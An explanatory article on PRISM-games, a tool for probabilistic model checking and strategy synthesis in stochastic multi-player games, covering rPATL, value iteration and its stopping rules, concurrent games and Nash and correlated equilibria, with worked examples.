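# PRISM-games: verification and strategy synthesis for stochastic multi-player games

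## What PRISM-games does and how a system is described to it

PRISM-games is a free software tool for analysing systems in which several decision-makers act and chance affects the outcome. Its typical user is a designer who controls only part of such a system. For example, an engineer writing the controller for an autonomous car cannot control the other road users, who have their own destinations, or know when a pedestrian will step into the road. Given a model of the system and a precisely stated goal, such as completing the journey, PRISM-games computes the highest probability of achieving the goal that the controller can guarantee, however the other road users behave. It also produces a rule for choosing the controller's actions that achieves this probability.

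PRISM-games extends PRISM, an older program for probabilistic model checking. Probabilistic model checking means computing, from a complete finite model of a system that involves chance, whether a stated quantitative property holds. PRISM handles models with at most one decision-maker, and PRISM-games adds support for models with two or more.

### From one decision-maker to several

The simplest model with both choice and chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each next state after the decision-maker takes an action.

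In *PRISM-games*, an overview of the tool, Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche describe two ways to interpret that single decision-maker. It can represent a hostile environment, in which case the analyst checks that the system behaves acceptably whatever the environment does. Or it can represent a controller, in which case the analyst looks for choices that make the system behave well, which is called strategy synthesis. A model of the car needs both interpretations at once, but an MDP allows only one.

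A stochastic game can represent both because it has several players. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) traces such games to Shapley's work in the 1950s. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to exactly one player. That player picks an action a in state s, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), as in an MDP. In a concurrent game, each player has a separate set of actions, and all players choose at once, without seeing each other's choices. The probability of the next state depends on the combination of actions, P(s, (a₁, …, aₙ), s′).

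In rock-paper-scissors, for example, whoever moves second wins every round if the players take turns, because they see the first move. If the players choose at the same time, neither has an advantage, and the best strategy for each is to pick each move with probability 1/3.

A strategy is a rule that tells a player which action to take, possibly at random, after each history of play. Memoryless strategies depend only on the current state, while finite-memory strategies also use an internal "mode" that changes as the game goes on. A coalition is a set of players who share a goal and follow a single combined strategy. Once every player's strategy is fixed, only chance affects the outcome, so every event has a definite probability. A coalition guarantees an event with probability 0.75 if it has a strategy under which the event has at least that probability, whatever strategies the other players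 use.

Many goals concern quantities other than probability. The modeller describes these with a reward structure, which attaches numbers to states or actions. The tool adds up these numbers during play. Despite the name, rewards often represent quantities to keep low, such as energy used or time elapsed.

### A run of the tool

The user starts by writing the system down in PRISM's modelling language. A model consists of modules, each with some variables of finite range and a list of guarded commands. A command has an action label, a guard (a condition on the variables) and one or more updates with their probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the example of three robots moving around a grid of six locations, numbered 0 to 5. One of robot 1's commands is

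`[east1] r1=0 -> 0.6:(r1'=1) + 0.4:(r1'=0)`

When robot 1 is at location 0, it may choose to go east. With probability 0.6 it arrives at location 1, and otherwise it stays where it was. The prime marks the value of a variable after the move.

A few lines at the top of the file assign action labels to players, so `east1` belongs to robot 1 and `east2` to robot 2. The model is turn-based, so a fourth module, the scheduler, makes the robots move one after another. It has a variable that cycles through 1, 2 and 3, and it shares the robots' action labels. Modules that share a label can only move together, when all their guards hold, so the scheduler allows only one robot to move at a time.

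PRISM-games builds the game from this text by following every command and every random outcome from the initial state until it finds no new states. The robots' variables allow 6 × 6 × 6 × 3 = 648 combinations, but some never arise because the commands prevent two robots from standing on location 5 together. The tool also checks that every state has at least one action and that all the actions in a state belong to the same player.

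Next the user states a property in a logic named rPATL. One example in the overview is that robot 1 can reach location 5 within 10 steps with probability at least 0.75, without entering location 1 (a hazard), whatever the other two robots do. This is false from the starting position, and the model is small enough that the result can be checked by hand. Robot 1 starts at location 0. Going east either leads into the hazard or leaves the robot in place. Going south leads to location 4, next to the goal, with probability 0.1, to the hazard with probability 0.1, and otherwise to location 3, where the robot is stuck permanently. From location 4 the robot can move to location 5 on its next turn, before either of the others can get there to block it. So the highest probability that robot 1 can guarantee is 0.1, by going south and then east. To get that number instead of a yes or no, the user writes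 `max=?` in place of the bound.

PRISM-games also outputs the strategy itself. According to the PRISM project's instructions, the user can step through the game in a simulator that displays the strategy's choice in each state, where `1->1.0` means "take action 1 with probability 1". The first paper on the tool, *PRISM-games* by Chen, Forejt and colleagues, describes exporting strategies to files and importing them.

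The paper also describes fixing a strategy and building a new game around it. For example, fixing player 1's strategy in a three-player game leaves a game between players 2 and 3, and the user can check further properties of it. The answers can differ from those for the original game, because there the tool calculates what players 2 and 3 can guarantee if player 1 works against them. In the new game, player 1 follows the fixed strategy.

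### The radio channel, and why simultaneous moves needed new language

A scheduler does not help when players choose at the same time, because whoever moves later sees what the earlier players did. Version 3.0 of the tool therefore extended the language to concurrent games. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) explain the extension in *PRISM-games 3.0* with an example of two users who share a radio channel. At each step, each user either transmits a message or waits. Each transmission uses one unit of energy, and a user with no energy left can only wait. If both users transmit at once, their transmissions may interfere.

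The person running the model sets three constants: the starting energy `emax`, the probability `q1` that a lone transmission succeeds, and the probability `q2` that two simultaneous transmissions do. A worked example on the PRISM website sets them to 2, 0.9 and 0.75.

| User 1 | User 2 | What happens | Energy spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| transmits | waits | user 1's message arrives with probability 0.9 | 1 by user 1 |
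| waits | transmits | user 2's message arrives with probability 0.9 | 1 by user 2 |
| transmits | transmits | both arrive with probability 0.75, otherwise neither does | 1 by each |
| waits | waits | nothing | none |

The older language could not express this table naturally, for a start because its modules move together only when they share an action label. Here user 1 picks between `t1` (transmit) and `w1` (wait) while user 2 picks between `t2` and `w2`, and no label is common to both. In version 3.0 players own modules instead of labels, each player chooses among the commands of its own module, and a command can carry a list of labels. The channel is a third module, which no player owns because it has no choices to make. Its command for the case where only user 1 transmits is

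`[t1,w2] true -> q1:(c'=false) + (1-q1):(c'=true)`

where `c` records whether the transmission failed. A similar command labelled `[t1,t2]` uses `q2`.

Whether user 1's message arrives therefore depends on what user 2 did, and the two users' outcomes are linked. In the old language, each module drew its own random outcome, and the probabilities multiplied. If both users transmit and each message gets through independently with probability 0.75, exactly one arrives with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. This never happens in the radio model, because a collision destroys both messages, so two independent draws cannot reproduce the model's behavior.

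The new language handles it by letting one module's update read another variable's new value. User 1's transmit command is

`[t1] e1>0 -> (s1'=c'?0:1) & (e1'=e1-1)`

The command applies when user 1's energy `e1` is positive, and it lowers `e1` by one. It also sets `s1`, which records whether user 1 has just sent a message, to 0 if the channel's new value `c'` is true and to 1 if it is false. User 2's command uses the same `c'`, so when both users transmit, they succeed or fail together. The only restriction is that such dependencies must not be circular. A single line defines user 2's module by copying user 1's and renaming the variables and actions.

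Rewards can be attached to states or to pairs of actions. Waiting resets `s1` to 0, so a reward of 1 in every state where `s1=1` counts the messages that user 1 has sent. A reward on the pair `[t1,t2]` counts how often the users transmit at the same time.

The PRISM example adds a counter of messages sent and gives each user the goal of sending two. These goals do not conflict, so the example uses an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither user gains by deviating alone. The tool returns a success probability of 0.81 for each user. In the resulting strategies, user 1 waits while user 2 transmits, until user 2 has sent two messages or no longer has enough energy to do so. Then user 1 takes over. Waiting does not lower user 1's chance of success because the goal has no deadline. Each user has enough energy for two transmissions, and both must succeed. Each transmission succeeds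 with probability 0.9 when the other user is silent, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If both users transmitted together each time, the probability would be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

### Releases and contributors

PRISM is much older than its game extension. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024), in *PRISM*, date the start of its development to 1998, at the University of Birmingham, and its first public release to 2001. It began as part of David Parker's PhD thesis, according to Parker's home page, *David Parker*. The PRISM news page gives these dates for PRISM-games:

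- February 2012: first release, for turn-based games.
- October 2015: version 2.0, with goals that combine several objectives and methods for building a strategy component by component.
- May 2020: version 3.0, after a beta in January, with concurrent games, equilibria and real-time models.
- November 2023: version 3.2, with further kinds of equilibrium and a more compact internal representation for turn-based games.
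- January 2026: version 3.2.2, which reads and writes turn-based games in UMB, a binary file format that several model checkers share.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (April 2026) extends the tool to games whose probabilities the modeller knows only imprecisely. PRISM, the base program, reached version 4.11 on 9 October 2026, according to its download page.

The project does not publish who wrote which parts, but the authorship of its papers gives a fair idea. Taolue Chen, Vojtěch Forejt, Marta Kwiatkowska, Parker and Aistis Simaitis wrote both the paper that introduced rPATL and the first tool paper. Clemens Wiltsche and Kwiatkowska co-wrote all four papers behind the multi-objective methods of version 2.0. Parker wrote none of these four but co-wrote the overview that explains how the tool implements the methods. Gethin Norman and Gabriel Santos joined Kwiatkowska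 and Parker for version 3.0. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (2021), Santos developed techniques for concurrent games that the tool now contains. Parker, who leads the development of PRISM itself from Oxford, is first on the PRISM site's list of PRISM-games developers. The list also includes Mateusz Ujma and leaves out Chen, presumably because it credits code and not theory.

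### Other tools for games

Chen and colleagues believed theirs was the first tool for quantitative verification of stochastic multi-player games. Earlier tools usually handled either games or probability, but not both. MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, verifies what groups of agents can bring about and what they know, in games without probabilities. A later variant, MCMAS-SLK, supports Nash equilibria, again without probabilities. Such tools could check whether a radio user is able to get a message through, but not how likely that is.

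Kwiatkowska and colleagues' 2020 paper describes Uppaal Stratego as combining machine learning, model checking and simulation to find strategies for stochastic games with clocks and prices. It is a more natural choice than PRISM-games where real time dominates, since PRISM-games accepts clocks only in turn-based games, which it translates into discrete time before solving them. Gambit, a general-purpose package for game theory, computes many kinds of equilibrium, but not for stochastic games.

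The developers of PRISM-games made these comparisons, which are now dated for turn-based games. By 2023, according to Parker, several actively developed tools could analyse such games and accept models in the PRISM-games language. Storm, another probabilistic model checker, can now also exchange stochastic games through UMB files. PRISM-games is still distinctive in its support for concurrent stochastic games.

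In PRISM-games, every player sees the full current state, so each radio user knows exactly how much energy the other has left. A real transmitter would usually have to estimate this. Partially observable stochastic games can model such hidden information, but Andriushchenko and colleagues still listed them in 2026 among the models that lack tool support.

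## How the tool computes what a coalition can guarantee

Full observation keeps the calculation manageable because players always know the current state, which contains everything that matters for the rest of the game. PRISM-games can therefore assign each state a single number, such as the highest probability of success that a coalition can guarantee from there. In a turn-based game, these numbers satisfy a set of equations, one per state, which the tool solves by repeated approximation.

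### The logic rPATL

In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues built rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards) from older logics. The coalition operator `<<C>>` comes from ATL, a logic for reasoning about what groups of players can achieve in games without chance. The probability operator `P` comes from PCTL, a logic for probabilistic systems.

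The formula `<<C>> P>=q [ψ]` is true in a state if the coalition C can guarantee the event ψ with probability at least q from there. The event takes one of three basic forms:

- `X φ`: φ holds in the next state.
- `φ1 U<=k φ2`: φ2 holds within k steps, and φ1 holds at every step before that.
- `φ1 U φ2`: the same without a step limit.

`F φ` ("eventually φ") abbreviates `true U φ`, and `G φ` means that φ always holds. The robot property from the previous section becomes `<<robot1>> P>=0.75 [ !"hazard1" U<=10 "goal1A" ]`, where `!` means "not".

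If such a formula is false, a theorem about zero-sum games implies that the remaining players have a strategy that keeps the probability below q. In numerical queries, `Pmax=?` stands for the highest probability the coalition can guarantee, and `Pmin=?` for the lowest it can enforce while the other players try to raise the probability.

Formulas can also contain other coalition formulas. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give this example in their overview:

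`<<robot1>> P<0.01 [ F !(<<robot3>> P>=0.95 [ G !"hazard3" ]) ]`

The nested formula means that robot 1 can ensure a probability below 0.01 of ever reaching a state where robot 3 can no longer guarantee a 0.95 probability of avoiding its hazard. The tool first finds all the states where the inner formula holds, then treats them as labelled states when it checks the outer formula. The inner formula concerns what robot 3 could do from a given state, even if it behaved differently on the way there.

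Chen and colleagues also defined a richer logic, rPATL*, for goals such as returning to a charging station infinitely often. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* that PRISM-games does not support this wider class of goals.

### Two players and one equation per state

To check a coalition formula, the tool treats the model as a two-player game, however many players it has. One player controls all the coalition's states, and an opponent controls all the others. The answer is a worst case because the players outside the coalition act as a single adversary, even if their real interests differ.

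Let x(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal that the coalition can guarantee from state s. It is 1 in goal states. Elsewhere

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), if the coalition chooses in s,

x(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), if the opponent chooses in s.

Value iteration starts with 0 in every state except the goal and applies these equations repeatedly. After k rounds, x(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps that the coalition can guarantee from s. A property with a limit of k steps therefore needs exactly k rounds. If there is no limit, x(s) converges to the required value as the rounds continue.

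Take a game with two decision states. In s0, player 1 chooses between a, which leads to s1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails, and b, which reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. In s1, player 2 chooses between c, which reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails, and d, which reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to s0. With player 1 alone as the coalition, the equations are

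x(s0) = max(0.8 · x(s1), 0.6)

x(s1) = min(0.9, 0.5 + 0.5 · x(s0)).

| Round | x(s0) | x(s1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.82 |

The numbers converge to x(s0) = 2/3 and x(s1) = 5/6. Comparing the actions at these values gives the strategies. In s0, a is worth 0.8 × 5/6 = 2/3 and b is worth only 0.6, so player 1 chooses a. In s1, player 1 gets 5/6 if player 2 chooses d and 0.9 if player 2 chooses c, so player 2 chooses d. Stopping after round 1 would have given a worse strategy, because a then appears to be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

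To test the guarantee, suppose player 1 always chooses a. If player 2 always replies with c, the probability of success is 0.72. If player 2 replies with d once and then always with c, the probability is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.72) = 0.688. If player 2 always replies with d, the probability is 2/3, and no other reply makes it lower. Player 1 cannot get more than 2/3 when player 2 always replies with d. Choosing b at once gives 0.6, and choosing a once and then b gives 0.64.

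If the two players form a coalition, the minimum in the second equation becomes a maximum. Player 2 then chooses c and the value of s0 rises to 0.72. So `<<1>> P>=0.7 [ F "goal" ]` is false in s0 and `<<1,2>> P>=0.7 [ F "goal" ]` is true.

### Rewards, memory and complexity

A reward property concerns the expected total reward collected before a run first reaches the target. Some runs may never reach it, and rPATL has three ways of assigning a reward to them.

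| Operator | Total for a run that never reaches the target | Typical use | Memory needed for the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `F∞` | infinite | time until an algorithm finishes | none |
| `Fc` | everything accumulated along the run | use of a resource | none |
| `F0` | zero | rewarding good behaviour without favouring runs that never finish | reward collected so far |

For `Fc`, the tool adds the current state's reward to the right-hand side of the equations and iterates from zero. For `F∞`, iterating from zero can give the wrong answer. Suppose a player who wants to minimise the total reward can either wait, with reward 0, or move to the target, with reward 5. The equation x = min(x, 5) holds for every x up to 5, so iterating from zero gives 0. But under `F∞` a path that never reaches the target has infinite total reward, so the correct value is 5. The tool therefore first replaces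 the zero rewards with small positive ones, which gives an overestimate, and then iterates downwards from it with the original rewards.

They also give an example of why `F0` requires memory. A single player earns 1 on each visit to a state. One action ends the game at the target. The other returns to the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end, where the total reward counts as zero. With k units collected, stopping is worth k and one more attempt is worth 0.9 × (k + 1), so continuing is better only while k is below 9. Stopping on the ninth visit earns 9 × 0.9⁸, or about 3.87, on average. A memoryless strategy must use the same action probabilities on every visit, and even the best one averages only 25/9, or about 2.78.

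The algorithm for `F0` tracks the accumulated reward up to a bound, which can be exponential in the size of the game. Beyond that bound, the best strategy maximises the probability of reaching the target. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write in their overview that PRISM-games produces optimal memoryless strategies for all three operators, but this cannot be right for `F0` in this example. Goals with a step limit can also require memory, since the best action may depend on how many steps remain.

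Chen and colleagues proved that checking rPATL is in NP ∩ coNP if the formula has no `F0` and writes its step limits in unary (a limit of k takes k symbols). Both "yes" and "no" answers then have short, quickly checkable proofs. The proof is a memoryless strategy. Fixing it leaves only one player with choices, and the resulting MDP can be solved in polynomial time. With `F0` the strategies can be exponentially large, and the general problem is in NEXP ∩ coNEXP, which allows exponential proof size and checking time. When they wrote, it was a long-standing open problem whether even the basic reachability game has a polynomial-time algorithm.

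### When to stop iterating

Value iteration usually approaches the answer without reaching it, so the tool needs a rule for stopping. Chen and colleagues stopped when the largest change in any state's value between rounds fell below a threshold. This works well in the two-state game because the error shrinks by a factor of 0.4 every two rounds, so a small change means little error remains.

The iteration can also stop far from the true value. For example, a state that stays put with probability 0.999999 and otherwise moves to the goal or to failure with equal probability has value 0.5. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000005. This change is below an absolute threshold of 0.000001, so the iteration stops with an answer that is almost zero. PRISM-games first analyses the graph to find states whose value is exactly 0 or 1, but that does not help here because this state's value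 is 0.5.

A relative test, which divides the change by the current value, is better but still not safe: with the same threshold, it would stop this example after about 693,000 rounds, at 0.25. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, a page of the base program's manual, a relative test with this threshold is the default, and the program reports an error if the values have not converged after 10,000 rounds. With those settings, this example would produce an error rather than a wrong number. Rerunning with a smaller threshold is a useful check, though not a proof. In this example, absolute thresholds of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ give about 0.4 and 0.49 if the limit on rounds is high enough.

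A better solution is to compute an upper estimate of the value as well as a lower one. The upper estimate starts at 1 in every state except those where failure is certain, and the algorithm stops when the two estimates are close enough. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) gave the first practical stopping rule of this kind for turn-based games in general. In the two-state game, the upper estimates for s0 are 0.8, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.688, so after four rounds the true value must lie between 0.64 and 0.688. For the state that rarely moves, narrowing the gap to 0.000001 takes about 13.8 million rounds, but the algorithm does not stop early with a wrong answer.

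Upper estimates can get stuck in cycles. Suppose state s leads only to state t, and in t the player can return to s or take a gamble worth 0.5. Both states are worth 0.5, but if both estimates start at 1, returning to s always looks better than the gamble. Since s takes its estimate from t, both estimates stay at 1. For MDPs, merging the states of such a cycle into one solves the problem. This does not work for games in general, because the opponent may control some of the exits and the states in a cycle can have different values. Kelmendi and colleagues instead look for sets of states in which the maximising player could stay, given the current estimates, and lower the upper estimates of those states to the value of the best exit. They repeat the search as the estimates change.

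Later work has made the method faster and more general. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2022) adapted two faster variants from simpler models. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) extended the approach to other goals, including long-run averages. *Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) presents PET2, a tool that implements this theory and reads models in PRISM's language. In the paper's experiments, PET2 outperformed PRISM-games, which returned some wrong results, so guaranteed bounds need not make a tool slower. PET2 does not cover total rewards, so it cannot replace PRISM-games for the reward properties described above.

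PRISM-games itself stops when the changes between iterations are small. Kelmendi and colleagues implemented their algorithm as an extension of it, but Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues still use a relative-difference test in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (2022), where they mention that more sophisticated methods exist. Meggendorfer and Weininger list PRISM-games among the tools without formal guarantees. PRISM does offer iteration from both sides, which its manual calls interval iteration, but only for Markov chains (models with no choices) and MDPs.

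That option could be used to check a result from PRISM-games, based on the same idea as the complexity proof. Fixing the coalition's synthesised strategy leaves an MDP, and interval iteration can bound the worst that the opponent can do in it. Apart from rounding errors, the strategy guarantees at least the lower bound. Doing the same with the opponent's strategy gives an upper limit on what any coalition strategy could achieve. Baier and colleagues propose certificates for games, which prove that a strategy keeps the system in a safe region with at least a given probability. Their proof-of-concept implementation uses PRISM-games as one component.

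### Several objectives at once

The multi-objective properties of version 2.0 let a user ask, for example, whether robot 1 has a strategy that keeps its expected energy use below one limit and its expected number of completed tasks above another, whatever the other robots do. For these properties, the tool computes the set of all combinations of values that the coalition can achieve from each state, rather than a single number per state.

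Suppose a robot can choose a short trip, which uses 2 units of energy and completes 1 task, or a long one, which uses 6 units and completes 3 tasks. Neither trip meets the goal of using at most 4 units and completing at least 2 tasks. Choosing each trip with probability 1/2 meets the goal on average, using 4 units and completing 2 tasks. The achievable combinations therefore include every mixture of the two trips. The trade-off curve, or Pareto set, consists of the achievable combinations where improving one objective would worsen another.

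The algorithm is again a form of value iteration, with a polytope (a region with flat sides and corners) in place of each number. Where the coalition chooses, the algorithm combines the polytopes of the available actions and adds all mixtures of their points. Where the opponent chooses, it keeps only the points that all the polytopes share, since the coalition must be able to achieve them whichever action the opponent picks. At a random move, it averages the polytopes, weighted by their probabilities. This step takes the most computation, because the average of two polytopes can have as many corners as the product of their corner counts. The tool can round off corners to save time, with some loss of precision.

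The resulting strategies usually need randomness and memory. Their memory consists of corners of the polytopes, which record how much of each objective the strategy still has to achieve.

For expected totals, the game must end with probability 1 under all strategies, as the two-state game does. For long-run averages, one side must be able to steer the game with certainty into any of the regions where play can settle permanently. All objectives in a query must be of the same type.

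The same methods can also build a controller from components. If one component guarantees A, and another guarantees B whenever A holds, their strategies together guarantee B, subject to fairness conditions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues keep the code for this in a separate branch, according to the tool's website.

### Timed games

*Verification and Control of Turn-Based Probabilistic Real-Time Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2019) extends turn-based games with clocks. In its example, a sender waits between 1 and 2 time units before transmitting a message. The other player, the medium, can then either delay the message by 1 to 2 units and deliver it with probability 0.5, or delay it by 4 units and deliver it for certain. The sender tries again after each loss and gives up after 24 units.

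The translation restricts clocks to whole-number values, because real values would give the game infinitely many states. Each clock stops one unit above the largest number it is compared with in any condition, so the clock for the 24-unit limit has 26 values, from 0 to 25. PRISM-games can then solve the result as an ordinary turn-based game.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the translation gives exactly the same optimal probabilities and expected costs as real-valued clocks. The model may use "at most 2" but not "less than 2", because with "less than 2" the best moment to act might be arbitrarily close to 2 without being a whole number. It also may not compare two clocks, and it must limit how long play can stay in any location. The translation can make the model large, since measuring the same system in tenths of a unit would give the 24-unit clock 242 values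 instead of 26.

### The symbolic engine

Until version 3.2, the tool stored every state and transition of a turn-based game separately. That version added a symbolic engine, which encodes players, states and actions as sequences of bits and stores the transition probabilities in a decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one bit and each path ends at a number. The diagram stores identical parts only once, so a regular model with millions of states can take up very little space. Value iteration works directly on the diagrams.

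Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared the two engines in their 2022 paper. These are some of their times in seconds:

| Model | States | Building: symbolic | Building: explicit | Checking: symbolic | Checking: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe navigation | 8,732,493 | 2.7 | 10,010 | 62.1 | 323.1 |
| Investors | 4,058,751 | 0.1 | 48.5 | 16.2 | 255.5 |
| Task scheduling | 9,623,138 | 4.6 | 169.2 | 6,636 | 1,934 |

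The symbolic engine was much faster at building the model and at the graph analysis that precedes value iteration. It was often slower at the numerical part, as in the scheduling model, probably because the values of different states become so varied during the iteration that there is little repeated structure for the diagrams to store compactly. The symbolic engine also stored strategies in less space, using 4.6 MB for the navigation model compared with the explicit engine's 33.3 MB. Kwiatkowska and colleagues have since added an improved version of the code to PRISM-games.

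## Simultaneous moves, separate goals and uncertain probabilities

The equations for turn-based games take a maximum in states where the coalition chooses and a minimum in states where the opponent chooses. In a concurrent game, both sides can choose in the same state, so neither operation alone gives that state's value. In *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) solve a small one-shot game in every state.

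### A matrix game in each state

Let the coalition choose a row of a table and the opponent a column. If x(s′) is the current estimate for each next state s′, the entry for row i and column j is

z(i, j) = Σ P(s, (aᵢ, bⱼ), s′) · x(s′).

This is the coalition's chance of success after that pair of actions. Suppose the entries in some state are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
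| Row 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If the opponent sees the row before choosing, row 1 is worth 0.2 and row 2 is worth 0.3, so the coalition can guarantee only 0.3. If the opponent does not see it, the coalition can guarantee more by choosing at random. Choosing row 1 with probability p gives 0.8 − 0.6p against column 1 and 0.3 + 0.6p against column 2. Both equal 0.55 at p = 5/12. Any other p makes one of them smaller, so 0.55 is the most the coalition can guarantee. The opponent can hold it to 0.55 by choosing each column with probability 1/2.

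For larger tables, PRISM-games uses linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. It chooses row probabilities that make v as large as possible while keeping the expected entry in every column at least v. The resulting v is the state's new estimate in value iteration, which again has no guaranteed error bound unless the property has a step limit. The strategy consists of the row probabilities from the last round, or from every round if there is a step limit.

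In some concurrent games, strategies can get arbitrarily close to the best value, but none achieves it. Suppose player 1 is hiding from player 2, who has one snowball. In each round, player 1 runs for home or stays hidden, while player 2 throws or waits. Player 1 loses if they run in the same round that player 2 throws. If player 2 throws while player 1 is hidden, the snowball is wasted and player 1 can then get home safely. If player 1 runs with probability 0.01 in each round, the chance of getting home is at least 0.99, and smaller probabilities bring it closer to 1. No strategy guarantees a probability of 1, because player 2 can wait forever if player 1 never runs, and player 1 risks being hit whenever there is a chance of running.

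### Two players with different goals

Take the two radio users again, now with two time slots and enough energy for one transmission each. A message gets through with probability 0.9 if its sender transmits alone and 0.2 if both transmit at once. If both wait in the first slot, both will transmit in the second, because it is their last chance. The choices in the first slot therefore lead to these success probabilities for users 1 and 2:

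| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| User 1 waits | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Under a zero-sum property, user 2 acts as a jammer. User 1's best strategy is then to choose between the two slots with equal probability, which guarantees it a 0.55 probability of success. But user 2 has its own message to send and gains nothing from jamming. If the users take turns, each succeeds with probability 0.9.

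A table with a separate number for each player is a bimatrix game. This one has three Nash equilibria, in which neither user can gain by changing strategy alone. In two of them, the users take turns, in one order or the other. In the third, both users toss coins, and each succeeds with probability 0.55. PRISM-games looks for a social-welfare optimal equilibrium, meaning one with the largest total. Here, the users take turns in such an equilibrium, and the total is 1.8. When the numbers are costs, PRISM-games looks for the smallest total.

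The user asks for such an equilibrium with a query like

`<<user1:user2>>max=? (P[F "sent1"] + P[F "sent2"])`

The tool requires the equilibrium to be subgame-perfect, meaning no player can gain by changing only its own strategy from any state, including states the players would not normally reach. This rules out empty threats, so user 1, for example, cannot get its way by threatening to waste its last chance to transmit.

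How players act depends on their goals as well as on the model. In a similar example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that both users transmit at once if each wants to be among the first to succeed.

### Searching for equilibria

In an equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability must be a best reply to the other player's strategy. PRISM-games passes this condition to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying both logical and arithmetic constraints. Each time the solver finds an equilibrium, the tool rules out that combination of used actions and searches for another. When none remain, it keeps the equilibrium with the largest total for the two players. If several tie, it chooses the one that is best for player 1, then the one that is best for player 2, and otherwise picks arbitrarily. The two orders of taking turns tie on all three criteria, so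 the choice between them is arbitrary.

This is much harder than solving a zero-sum table. With 16 actions per player, there are over 4.2 billion possible combinations of which actions each player uses, and some games have many equilibria. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' tests, one 16-action game had 103 equilibria and took 765 seconds. A 12-action game in which players benefit from choosing different actions had 523,251 equilibria and took 6,368 seconds. Value iteration has to solve a table like this for every undecided state in every round, although most models offer only a few actions per state.

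Once one player's goal has succeeded or failed for good, the tool assumes that this player will help the other, which leaves an easier problem with a single decision-maker. This is consistent with equilibrium because the first player has nothing left to gain or lose, although a player in that position might not choose to help.

If both goals have step limits, the tool works backwards from the last step and finds an exact equilibrium. Without limits, an exact equilibrium may not exist. The snowball game has none, because whatever player 1 does, either player 1 or player 2 could do better. Value iteration also has to stop after finitely many rounds. The tool therefore computes an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

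Kwiatkowska and colleagues proved that enough rounds achieve any positive ε, provided that each player's goal is certain to be settled eventually, whatever the players do. Without this condition, which the snowball game violates, the values can oscillate forever. The proof gives no rule for when to stop, but the user can afterwards calculate how much a player would gain by deviating. Kwiatkowska and colleagues did this for all their case studies that had no step limit and found ε = 0 in each.

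### Will the players follow the same equilibrium?

An equilibrium provides a weaker assurance than a worst-case guarantee. If each radio user follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, both transmit in the first slot and each succeeds with probability only 0.2. If each expects the other to go first, both wait and then collide in the second slot, with the same result. The definition of equilibrium gives separately built devices no way to choose the same one. An equilibrium also only rules out gains from one player deviating alone, so two players might still gain by deviating together.

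Even if the users agree on an order, a faulty or hostile user 2 can reduce user 1's chance to 0.2, whereas tossing a coin would guarantee 0.55. So equilibria are most useful when one designer can give every player its strategy, as in a communication protocol. In an equilibrium, no user has a reason to reprogram its device. A designer who controls only one player is safer relying on the zero-sum value.

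Later versions of the tool address part of this problem with correlated equilibria. A random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs. For example, a shared coin toss could decide which radio user goes first. Each would still succeed with probability 0.9, and neither would always have to wait. The users must still agree on the signal and trust it.

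Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, find these equilibria by linear programming. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of actions. For each player i, recommended action a and alternative a′, the constraint is

Σ p(a, b) · (uᵢ(a, b) − uᵢ(a′, b)) ≥ 0,

where b ranges over the other players' actions and uᵢ is player i's payoff. In words, a player who is told to play a must not expect to do better with a′. The program then maximises the players' total payoff. In a stochastic game, the tool solves such a program in each state and the players receive a new signal at each step.

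The same paper introduced social fairness, another way to choose among equilibria, which minimises the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the paper's example, three cars meet at an intersection, and car 2's path crosses the paths of both other cars. A car gets 5 for proceeding safely and −5 for yielding, but if all three yield, each gets −10. A car in a collision gets −100 or −1,000, depending on who had the right of way.

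| Equilibrium | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total, Nash or correlated | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Fairest Nash | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 |
| Fairest correlated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

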